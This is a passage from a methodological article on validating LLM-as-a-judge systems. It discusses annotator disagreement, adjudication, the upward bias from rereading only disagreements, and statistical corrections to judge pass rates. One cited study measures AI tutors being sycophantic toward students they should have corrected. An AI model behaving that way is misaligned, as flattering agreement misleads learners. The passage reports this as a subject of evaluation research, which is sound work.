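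A judge can also match a group as a whole and still disagree with part of it. In one dataset, 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and the researchers divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed with panels drawn from all the raters, but only one of them passed in all 13 groups. An audit of research reports could test judges against each profession separately. If doctors and statisticians both rely on the reports, a judge might pass with mixed panels and fail with statisticians alone.

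### Reports with more than one defensible label

All of these comparisons require each annotator to choose one label, even for a report that could reasonably receive either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a rating criterion has several valid interpretations. A rubric might ask whether a report covers "the main risks" of a drug without saying whether rare side effects count. Both "sufficient" and "insufficient" would then be defensible for a report that leaves them out, but an annotator who must choose one label can't record that the other is also defensible.

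An earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), divides the variation in human labels into three parts. People may interpret the item differently, they may make careless errors, and those who find more than one label reasonable have to pick one. The last part can be large. Suppose that 40% of qualified readers think only "sufficient" is defensible for a certain report, 20% think only "insufficient" is, and 40% think both are. If t is the share of this last group who choose "sufficient" when forced, and nobody makes careless errors, then

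share labelled sufficient = 0.40 + 0.40 × t

Suppose 40% of readers think only "sufficient" is a reasonable label for a report, 20% think only the other label is, and 40% think both are. If three-quarters of this last group choose "sufficient", 70% of all readers will give that label. If only a quarter do, 50% will, even though readers' opinions of the report are the same. A judge could match those opinions exactly and still disagree with most annotators because it resolves doubtful cases the other way. Someone who knows only that 70% of readers chose "sufficient" can't work out how many of them also thought the other label was reasonable.

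Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking annotators for a *response set*, meaning every label they consider reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, this is the same as adding a third option, "both are defensible", and telling annotators to use it whenever it applies. In the earlier version of their paper, they tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual method compares forced choices with a single label per item. The judge that looked best by that method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable labels.

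In the running example, the annotators could mark response sets for the 100 reports they both read. If most of their disagreements are about reports that both consider borderline, a clearer rubric would help more than a better judge. If one annotator is certain a report is sufficient and the other is certain it isn't, either they have different standards or one of them has missed something.

Response sets also make it easier for a judge to score well, because either verdict counts as right when both labels are defensible. If an annotator marks "both" on half of the reports, the judge cannot be scored wrong on that half. Researchers should therefore report how often annotators marked "both", and give the judge's agreement separately for the reports with only one defensible label.

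The mathematical model behind this work assumes that all raters make careless errors equally often, and that raters who would accept both labels choose between them in the same way. Guerdan and colleagues assume equal error rates to keep the model simple. The second assumption seems doubtful for judgements of sufficiency, since a cautious reader would probably fail a borderline report that a less cautious one would pass.

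### Separating strict graders from weak reports

Differences in strictness are easier to handle if they are part of the analysis from the start. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has proposed a statistical model that estimates the effects of graders and of the items they grade at the same time. In a simple version for scores,

score = overall average + report's quality + grader's leniency + grader's preference for a system + random error

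For pass-or-fail verdicts, a model of this kind adds the same effects on the scale of log odds instead of directly to the score.

Suppose that, on the same reports, the first annotator's scores average 6.0 out of 10, the second's 5.0 and the judge's 6.5. With only the first annotator, the judge would seem half a point too generous, but the annotator could just as well be half a point too strict. The second annotator's average is 1.5 points below the judge's, but it is also a full point below the first annotator's, so it is hard to say that the judge is unusually generous for a grader.

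This kind of general leniency may not matter much when comparing two AI systems, because it raises both systems' scores. The preference term is more serious. If both annotators give the two systems the same average score, but the judge gives one 7.0 and the other 6.0, the judge's ranking may come entirely from its preference. This could easily go unnoticed in agreement figures calculated over all reports.

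The model still can't show whether the judge's taste is wrong or both annotators have overlooked something. It also needs more annotators to estimate how much qualified readers normally differ, even if each annotator reads only a few of the reports. Two annotators provide only one difference, which might be unusually large or small by chance, and having them read more reports would only measure that difference more precisely.

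## What an adjudicated subset adds, and the bias from adjudicating only disagreements

A second annotator's labels show where two people disagree about a report, but not who is right. Adjudication settles the final label and can correct many of the mistakes in a small audit. But if researchers adjudicate only the reports on which the judge and the annotator disagreed, adjudication can make the judge look much better than it is.

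### How adjudication works

The two annotators in the last section disagreed on 12 of the 100 reports. A careful adjudication would go like this:

1. Each annotator labels every report alone and blind.
2. Each annotator writes a short reason for the label and names the passage, table or source behind it.
3. The researchers save these labels and calculate agreement from them.
4. They pick the reports to adjudicate by a rule they fixed in advance, such as all 12 disagreements and a random 10 of the 88 agreements.
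5. The annotators discuss each of these reports, or a senior reader decides. Nobody involved sees the judge's verdict.
6. The researchers record the final label and the reason for it beside the original labels, which they keep.

The written reasons can save the senior reader a lot of time. If one annotator failed a report because a cited textbook contradicts it, the senior reader can go straight to the textbook. But it is safer for the senior reader to record a first verdict before looking at the reasons. Otherwise, agreement between two annotators will discourage the senior reader from taking a fresh look at the report.

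An agreement figure has to come from labels given before discussion. The two annotators in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), for example, agreed on 84% of items before they reconciled their labels, and the paper reports that figure as the measure of its rubric.

Hiding the judge's verdict prevents *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) observed anchoring in crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, but left open whether experts would resist it better. To avoid this, *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's output only after they had chosen their own labels.

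In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, annotators first labelled independently, then reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and reasoning. On review, they found many of the judge's labels acceptable. The paper warns against treating this second result as an independent measure of agreement.

### Majority vote, consensus and expert decision

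A majority vote is the simplest way to settle a label. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of reports, and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on only 2.8%:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore removes most careless slips, but not a mistake that most of the annotators share. It can also discard the only correct label. If only one of three annotators opens the cited textbook and finds the contradiction, the other two outvote that annotator.

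*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, took the majority label of three annotators for each of 997 responses. One judge matched this label 90.8% of the time and another 91.5%. The paper calls the majority label the "human consensus", which is not how the term is usually used. Weissfeld, Baselski and colleagues (2024), in *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, describe consensus as a solution that everyone in a group can accept after discussion, rather than unanimity or the majority's preference.

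In a discussion, an annotator who has checked a textbook can show it to the other two. But people may also give way to whoever is most senior or most stubborn, and readers can't tell from the final label whether that happened or the evidence changed their minds.

Asking an expert is a good way to settle technical questions that the annotators can't answer, but the labels will then include the expert's mistakes and reflect the expert's view of how much evidence is enough. If the same person decides every disputed report, the audit again depends on one person, at least for the hardest reports.

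Some procedures combine these methods and count the judge's own verdict toward the final label. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two collections of news summaries that people had labelled for unsupported statements. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same summaries. When the original label and the two models' labels were not unanimous, two adjudicators reread the summary and discussed any difference between them. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority among the original label, the two models' labels and the two adjudicators' labels.

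When the adjudicators split evenly, their votes cancelled out. If both models had disagreed with the original label, the models' answer then won by three votes to two and became the "adjudicated" label.

### What happened when TREC annotators saw the judge's label

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared labels that people gave with and without seeing a judge's verdict, then had another person reread some of the disagreements. Forty-five AI systems had answered questions taken from web searches and cited a source for their sentences. Annotators at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the judge, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, both labelled whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave it full, partial or no support.

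The annotators labeled 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels and 14 others after seeing them. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label in view |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact matches | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Annotators' labels that were "no support" | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4o's labels that were "no support" | 18% | 19% |
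| GPT-4o said "full", annotator said "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

Anchoring probably explains part of the 16-point rise in exact matches, but we can't tell how much from this study because the second set of topics may have been easier. The last row is slight evidence for anchoring. Easier topics should have made the most extreme disagreements rarer too, but these stayed about as common, while other disagreements fell from 38% of all labels to 22%. We would expect this pattern if annotators accepted GPT-4o's label in close cases and overruled it when it seemed plainly wrong. A direct test would assign the same sentences at random to annotators who see the label and annotators who don't.

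The researchers then drew 15 disagreements at random from each topic, or 537 in all after a few dropped out. Another annotator labelled these from scratch:

| The independent annotator agreed with | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| The original annotator | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

Some of the original labels were clearly mistakes. One sentence said that Taylor Swift's first Hollywood romance, with Joe Jonas, was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage said the same, but the annotator marked the sentence "no support". GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as confusing police with security specialists and overlooking the ends of sentences.

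The result still depends heavily on who the independent annotator was. They gave "full support" to half of the disputed sentences, while the original annotators had given "no support" to 47% of them. The independent annotator may have required less evidence, as GPT-4o did, and a stricter person might have agreed with NIST's annotators more often. A second language model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly than the independent annotator did, but this adds little evidence because language models tend to share errors.

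When GPT-4o and an annotator disagreed, another person chose GPT-4o's label more often. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human annotators, but the data don't support a conclusion that broad. The two had disagreed on all 537 sentences that were reread, so the rereading couldn't find errors that both had made.

Suppose the independent annotator was always right and the sampled disagreements are typical. GPT-4o's accuracy on the from-scratch topics is then higher than the annotators' by about

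0.44 × (51 − 31) = 9 percentage points

Errors on sentences where GPT-4o and the annotators agreed lower both accuracies equally, so they don't change the gap between them. If every agreement was correct, GPT-4o's accuracy is about 78% and the annotators' is about 70%. If a quarter of the agreements were wrong, the accuracies are about 64% and 56%.

### Why rereading only the disagreements favours the judge

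The judge and the annotator disagreed on 15 of the 100 reports in the audit. Suppose a senior reader rereads those 15 and agrees with the judge on eight. If the researchers change the annotator's labels on those eight, the judge's accuracy rises from 85% to 93%.

No decision by the senior reader could have lowered it. Rereading can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rereads the 85 agreements, so none of them can become a disagreement. If the senior reader backs the judge on k of the 15 reports,

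revised accuracy = (85 + k) / 100

which is always between 85% and 100%. A senior reader who tossed a coin for each report would raise the judge's accuracy to 92.5% on average, nearly the same as the 93% above. The annotator's accuracy, measured against the revised labels, would be 92%, so the procedure flatters both of them.

Medical researchers call adjudicating only the disagreements *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against using it to estimate accuracy. In one of the guidance's examples, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients (95.9%) whose true condition is known. A perfect third test agrees with the new one on eight of the nine disagreements, so the new test appears to be right about 219 patients (99.5%). But both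 tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, so the new test was right about only 212 (96.4%).

The same subtraction applies to the research reports. If the senior reader was right about all 15 and s of the 85 agreements are shared errors, then

judge's accuracy = (93 − s) / 100

The revised 93% is closer to the truth than the original 85% if there are fewer than four shared errors, and the original is closer if there are more than four. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) make the same point about medical tests in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, that either figure may be less biased and that nobody can tell which without examining some of the agreements.

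Atasoy and colleagues provide a recent example with language models. In the smaller of their two collections, the original label and both models agreed on 194 of 235 summaries, and the researchers treated those labels as correct. The adjudicators reread the other 41 and could see the original label and the models' explanations as they did so.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Sided with the model, out of 41 | Accuracy if a coin had decided |
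|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 18 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 32 | 91.3% |

When two models are compared, a reread triggered by one can change a label that the other had matched, and GPT lost six summaries this way. Its accuracy rose, but by less than it would have on average if the adjudicators had tossed coins, so the increase is no evidence that the original labels underrated GPT. Gemini's accuracy rose by more than coin tosses would have raised it, so the adjudicators did prefer its answers, although they had read its explanations first. If 20 of the 194 unexamined labels were wrong, Gemini's accuracy would fall back to its original value.

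Rereading disagreements is still a good way to compare two graders. In the running example, the senior reader backed the judge on eight reports and the annotator on seven. The two graders agreed on the other 85, so the judge was right about one more report than the annotator, whether or not those shared grades were correct. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a much cheaper judge that returns probabilities but no text. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, blinded adjudication supported GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed items and JEV on one. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 is the better judge of such questions, but it doesn't show how accurate either judge is.

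The safest way to publish such a result is to report it separately and leave the original table unchanged, as *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* does. In that study, a third test matched the new one on 55 of 86 disputed results (64%), but the researchers didn't reclassify any of them, because the third test could also be wrong and they had run it only on disputed samples.

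### Checking some of the agreements too

To estimate the judge's accuracy, the senior reader also has to read some of the reports on which the judge and the annotator agreed. Suppose the senior reader takes a random 20 of the 85 and finds that both were wrong on two. The other 18 are right, so about 90% of all the agreements should be right:

judge's accuracy = (85 × 18/20 + 8) / 100 = 84.5%

The whole gain from rereading the disagreements has disappeared. Correcting only the two labels would have given 91% by treating the 65 unread agreements as correct. Each of the 20 reports has to represent 85/20 = 4.25 reports, as in the inverse-probability weighting described earlier.

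In general, the researchers sort the N reports by the pair of verdicts they received. If a group has N_g reports and the senior reader checks a random m_g of them and finds the judge right on r_g, then

judge's accuracy = sum over the groups of (N_g / N) × (r_g / m_g)

Keeping all four groups separate also gives estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the 20 agreements were 14 shared passes and six shared fails, and both errors were among the passes:

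| Verdicts | Reports | Checked | Found sufficient | Estimated sufficient | Estimated insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both passed | 60 | 14 | 12 | 51.4 | 8.6 |
| Only the judge passed | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the annotator passed | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Both failed | 25 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

An estimated 41.6 reports are insufficient, and the judge correctly failed 28 of them, so its specificity is 67%. The original audit's estimate was 71%. Rereading only the disagreements would have raised the estimate to 85%, which would have badly misled anyone worried about insufficient reports passing.

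The same table gives the annotator a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 72%, which a single-annotator audit can't supply.

With only 20 checks, all of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for 18 out of 20 runs from 70% to 97%, which puts the judge's accuracy on these 100 reports anywhere from about 67% to 91%. Specificity is even less certain, with a range of about 49% to 79%, because it depends on two errors in 14 shared passes. The ranges for all 1,000 reports would be wider.

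Even if the senior reader had found no errors in the 20 agreements, the judge's accuracy could have been as low as 79%. Checking 40 agreements and finding four wrong would narrow the range to about 73% to 90%, but would take 400 hours of reading instead of 200. So a small sample of agreements can show that 93% isn't a reliable figure, but it can't give a precise estimate of the judge's accuracy.

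The weighting also assumes that the senior reader is right. The FDA guidance requires the deciding test to be a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth, but research reports rarely have one. If the senior reader misses the same faults as the judge and the annotator, weighting cannot correct for them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) calls for more research on whether designs that check some agreements remove enough of the bias.

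*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) shows that even a modest sample of agreements can reveal errors that both judges made. Two judges decided whether AI tutors had been sycophantic, meaning that the tutors had gone along with a student they should have corrected. The researchers reviewed all 530 responses on which the judges disagreed and a random sample of 100 on which they agreed. They labelled 520 of the 530 as sycophantic, and among the 100 they found ten sycophantic responses that both judges had passed.

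They replaced the judges' labels on the responses they had read and kept the judges' labels on the rest. But if ten of 100 agreements were wrong, about 10% of the unread agreements are probably wrong too, with an interval of 6% to 17%. All ten errors were in the same direction, so the published rates of sycophancy are probably too low. Weighting the ten errors would have roughly corrected for this.

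Having an expert check only part of each group can save a lot of expert time when the first labels are quick to produce. In an invented example from Hawkins and colleagues, researchers use a new test and another cheap test to sort 3,000 specimens into four groups, then check 200 from each group with a perfect but expensive test. These 800 expensive tests estimate the new test's sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 would if researchers compared the new test directly with the perfect one. A project could do the same with citations, if a student can check one in a few minutes and an expert needs to see only a few hundred. The saving is much smaller for long reports, where the first annotator's reading already takes most of the time.

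### Choosing what to adjudicate without looking at the judge

Discrepant analysis is biased because the judge's verdicts determine which labels can change. Adjudicating the reports on which the *annotators* disagree doesn't have this problem. The judge's verdicts don't affect which 12 reports the two annotators disagree on, so correcting those labels can lower the judge's accuracy as well as raise it.

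In *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models could tell whether a passage was relevant to a question. Three people from a pool of seven labelled each of 500 passages, and the majority label became the reference. All three agreed on 351 passages. A specialist then examined only the other 149, and the number of relevant passages rose by six, from 30% to 31% of the total.

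The models' F1 scores against the corrected labels were 1.4% higher on average. This small rise suggests that the majority made a few mistakes that the models avoided. It is better evidence than a larger rise from discrepant analysis would be, because the scores could also have fallen. But the specialist didn't check the 351 unanimous passages, so any mistake all three people made is still in the reference.

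In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) checked both a random sample and every item of one kind. They had five AI methods look for known security flaws in 50 pieces of code, and a GPT-5.4 judge decided whether each finding matched the known flaw. Two doctoral students in security labelled a random 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions and agreed with each other on all 50. The judge agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two.

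The researchers also checked every finding that the judge had accepted and found one false acceptance. They could check them all because the judge rejected most findings, and doing so protects the main result from false acceptances, which would inflate it. The check wasn't blind, since the researchers knew that the judge had accepted each finding, but they could compare each one with the official description of the flaw and the code that fixed it.

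The rejections are less certain. Two wrongful rejections in 50 findings is a rate of 4%, with an interval from 1% to 13%, and the five methods reported about 900 findings in total. According to the judge, Liu and Böhme's own method found 39 of the 50 flaws. When they studied the other 11 to see what had gone wrong, they concluded that the judge was mistaken about two, which would make the total 41, but they left the published figure at 39. Correcting it would have favoured their own method unless they had also reread the other methods' misses just as closely.

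## Using audit labels to estimate scores and rank systems

An audit measures how often a judge and an annotator agree. Its labels can also help with what most people who use a judge want to know, such as what share of an AI system's reports are sufficient, or which of two systems writes better reports.

Suppose the judge in the running example passes 740 of the 1,000 reports, or 74%. In the audited sample of 100, it passed 70 and the annotator passed 65, so 74% is probably too high. Researchers have two standard ways to correct it.

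### Two corrections for a judge's pass rate

The older correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language model judges. If θ is the share of reports that are sufficient, the judge's pass rate is the sum of its correct passes and its mistaken ones:

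pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving this for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.74 + 0.714 − 1) / (0.923 + 0.714 − 1) = 0.454 / 0.637 = 71%

The uncertainty comes from the 1,000 verdicts, the 35 reports behind the specificity and the 65 behind the sensitivity. In that order, the variance is

(0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000 + 0.287² × 0.714 × 0.286 / 35 + 0.713² × 0.923 × 0.077 / 65) / 0.637² = 0.0030

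The square root of the variance is the standard error, 5.5 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 11 points. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the human labels. Even if the judge had graded a million reports, the interval would still be plus or minus 10 points.

*Prediction-powered inference* is simpler. In the sample, the judge's pass rate was five points above the annotator's, so we subtract five points from the judge's overall pass rate:

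θ = 0.74 − (0.70 − 0.65) = 69%

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance. With 15 disagreements in the 100 audited reports and a five-point gap, it is

0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000 + (0.15 − 0.05²) / 100 = 0.0017

which makes the interval plus or minus 8 points.

The third option is to ignore the judge. The annotator passed 65 of 100 randomly chosen reports, so the estimated pass rate is 65%, plus or minus 9 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100)).

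| Method | Share of sufficient reports | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 74% | – |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 71% | ± 11 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 69% | ± 8 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | 65% | ± 9 points |

The last three estimates differ because the judge passed 74% of all the reports but only 70% of the audited ones. Without that four-point gap, they would all be 65%. The sensitivity-specificity correction divides the gap by 0.637, which adds about six points to the annotator's 65%. Prediction-powered inference adds just the four points, and the estimate from the human labels alone stays at 65%.

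A gap of four points could easily be luck in drawing the sample. Chen and colleagues discuss a refinement that allows for this. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it amounts to estimating how often the annotator would pass each kind of report. The annotator passed 60 of the 70 reports that the judge passed and 5 of the 30 that it failed, so

θ = 0.74 × 60/70 + 0.26 × 5/30 = 68%

with an interval of plus or minus 7 points. This is the narrowest interval of the four. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, even the simple version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction.

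These precision results assume that the labelled reports are a random sample of the ones being scored. Suppose instead that the 100 labels came from last year's reports, and the judge passes only 40% of this year's. Prediction-powered inference would give 35%, while the sensitivity-specificity correction would give 18%. If the judge classifies both sufficient and insufficient reports as accurately as it did last year, 18% is right and 35% is far too high, because a batch with more insufficient reports has more that the judge can pass by mistake. Lee and colleagues recommend their correction mainly for this situation. Their correction makes the strong assumption that the judge's error rates stay the same, but a judge may detect bad work more reliably in one batch than in another.

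All three figures estimate the share of reports that this annotator would pass, so a stricter annotator would have produced lower ones. In the last section, a senior reader's checks implied that about 58 of the 100 audited reports were sufficient, not 65. The intervals above don't account for this kind of difference, but researchers who know the annotator's error rates can correct for them first.

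### When a judge saves human labels

The sensitivity-specificity correction has a wider interval than the human labels alone, even though it uses the same 100 labels plus 1,000 verdicts. This is because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and doesn't use the direct evidence that 65 of 100 randomly chosen reports were sufficient.

Choi and colleagues studied how often this happens. They compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate a judge with the number needed to estimate the score directly, at the same precision. If s is the judge's sensitivity and f is the share of insufficient items it passes, the ratio of direct labels to calibration labels is

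θ(1 − θ)(s − f)² / (θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f)))²

Using the judge saves labels if this ratio is above 1. In the running example it is 0.84, so we would need about 119 labels to calibrate the judge and match the precision of 100 direct labels. That is a best case, because it assumes unlimited free verdicts from the judge and the ideal mix of sufficient and insufficient reports in the calibration set. Getting that mix would take extra reading, because nobody knows which reports are sufficient before reading them.

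Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, giving 56 pairs of a judge and a model under test. Calibrating the judge needed fewer labels than direct auditing in only six of those pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images.

Judges with similar accuracy had very different effects on the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as auditing directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often. When GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy was 89%, and calibration needed about 31% fewer labels than a direct audit.

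The cost of running the judge can cancel the saving. In the six favourable pairs, the judge saved money only when a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. Running costs would hardly matter for research reports, where one label can take ten hours of an expert's time.

Choi and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume that a judge saves human work, but it applies to the sensitivity-specificity correction. They did not test prediction-powered inference, which does use the labels as direct evidence. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for the saving with a closely related method. If people label n of N reports and the correlation between their labels and the judge's verdicts is ρ, the result is as precise as n\* human labels alone, where

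1/n\* = (1/N) × (1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²))

In the running example ρ is 0.66, so 100 labels combined with 1,000 verdicts give about the same precision as 166 labels alone. To match the precision of 200 labels alone, the project would need about 123 labels with the same verdicts. More verdicts would reduce that number only slightly, to no fewer than 200 × (1 − ρ²), or about 112.

Kim argues that researchers waste human labels when they use them to approve a judge and then report only the judge's scores. With prediction-powered inference or Kim's method, researchers use the same labels to measure the judge's errors and improve the final estimate.

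### Why each system needs its own labels

Using one set of labels for several AI systems would save a lot of reading. An auditor could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on system A's reports, then use them to correct the scores of systems B and C. This works if the judge's error rates are the same for every system, but the corrected scores can be badly wrong if they differ.

Suppose that 65% of the reports from both A and B are sufficient. The judge catches 71% of A's insufficient reports but only 60% of B's, perhaps because B writes more fluently. As a result, it passes 70% of A's reports and 74% of B's. If we correct both scores with the error rates from A's reports, A gets 65% and B gets 71%. The correction widens B's false lead from four points to six because it treats the judge's extra leniency toward B as evidence that B's reports are better, and divides the gap between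 the pass rates by 0.637.

That divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. The closer it is to 0, the more the correction magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two systems.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how severe this can become. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small models, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged their answers. In biology, J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points better:

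| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen in biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity-specificity, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity-specificity, separate labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Refined prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the scores with shared labels made the comparison much worse, and nothing in the interval indicated a problem. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overestimated its lead, with an interval that just missed the true value.

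Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with its interval. A clear difference is a reason not to share labels, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0. In the invented example above, even 100 labelled reports from each system would give an interval of about ±0.24 for the difference in J, which is too wide to detect a true difference of 0.11.

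### Choosing which reports to label

*Stratified* auditing divides the batch into groups and draws a random sample of reports from each, instead of drawing one sample from the whole batch. This helps when the groups differ in quality, because the number of reports from each group is no longer left to chance. The final estimate weights each group by its size in the batch.

Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence. That confidence was often misplaced, but this didn't bias the estimates, because the researchers used it only to form the groups. With 200 labels spread in proportion to the groups' sizes, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample of 200. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in one or two groups, which got too few labels.

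In theory, a group should get labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. A group therefore needs more labels if its reports are evenly split between sufficient and insufficient than if nearly all are sufficient. In the running example, about 73 of 100 labels would go to reports the judge passed and 27 to those it failed. This is almost the same as their shares of the batch, so dividing the labels in proportion to group size alone would work about as well.

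Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, estimated agreement between people and three models that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Grouping documents by the model's verdict cut the number of human labels needed by up to 85%. The saving is largest when one kind of verdict is much more reliable than another. In the running example, the annotator agreed with 86% of the judge's passes and 83% of its fails, so grouping by verdict would save almost no labels when estimating agreement.

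*Adaptive* auditing uses the labels collected so far to decide what to label next. In Choi and colleagues' version, the annotator first labels about ten items from each group, then labels more items, mainly from groups that are large or have mixed labels. The analysis has to keep the two stages separate. The first stage's results determine how many items from each group are labeled in the second, so simply pooling the labels can bias the estimate.

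Some auditors also want to stop labelling as soon as the answer is clear. If they check an ordinary 95% interval after every label and stop when it looks convincing, they will reach a wrong conclusion more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to be misled. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, construct intervals that remain valid whenever labelling stops. Their method prioritises labelling items whose human label is hard to predict from the judges' outputs. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

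However, an audit that can stop at any time needs many more labels than one with its size fixed in advance. An ordinary random audit of fixed size needs at most 385 labels for an interval of that width, so a project that can choose the number beforehand should usually do so.

### Why rankings can survive disagreement

Many evaluations need only an order of systems, which can be easier to get right than the scores. Suppose an annotator passes 95% of truly sufficient reports and 10% of truly insufficient ones, whichever system wrote them. The difference between two systems' scores is then

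observed difference = (0.95 − 0.10) × true difference

Apart from sampling error, the annotator's errors shrink every difference between systems' scores by 15% but never reverse one. A judge whose error rates don't depend on the system also shrinks the differences without reversing them.

The best-known evidence for stable rankings comes from TREC, the series of search-engine tests mentioned earlier. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether changing the annotators changed the ranking of search systems. NIST, which runs TREC, collected three independent sets of labels for 48 search topics, one from each topic's main annotator and two from other annotators. In all, 14 people took part.

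On average, two annotators agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either marked relevant to a topic, but these disagreements hardly changed the rankings of systems. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings from different sets of labels, which means about 3% of the pairs of systems swapped places. The result held for other topics, measures of search quality and kinds of annotator, and when the labels came from a group's opinion instead of one person's.

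*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated the exercise with more recent search systems, adding two annotators for each topic in TREC's 2019 Deep Learning test. Agreement between annotators was again low, but the ranking of systems was again stable.

This is encouraging for an audit by one annotator, but TREC compares dozens of systems, many of them far apart in quality, and each score combines labels for many documents. A project that compares two similar AI systems might have only 50 labelled research reports from each. The 95% interval for the difference would then be about plus or minus 19 points, so even a perfect annotator could easily get the order wrong.

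The stability also requires that labelling errors not favour one system. Suppose 62% of A's reports and 65% of B's are sufficient. An annotator labels all of A's reports correctly but dislikes B's style and wrongly fails one in ten of its sufficient reports. B's score drops to 58.5%, and A appears better. If each system has the same number of reports, the annotator has still labelled about 97% of all the reports correctly.

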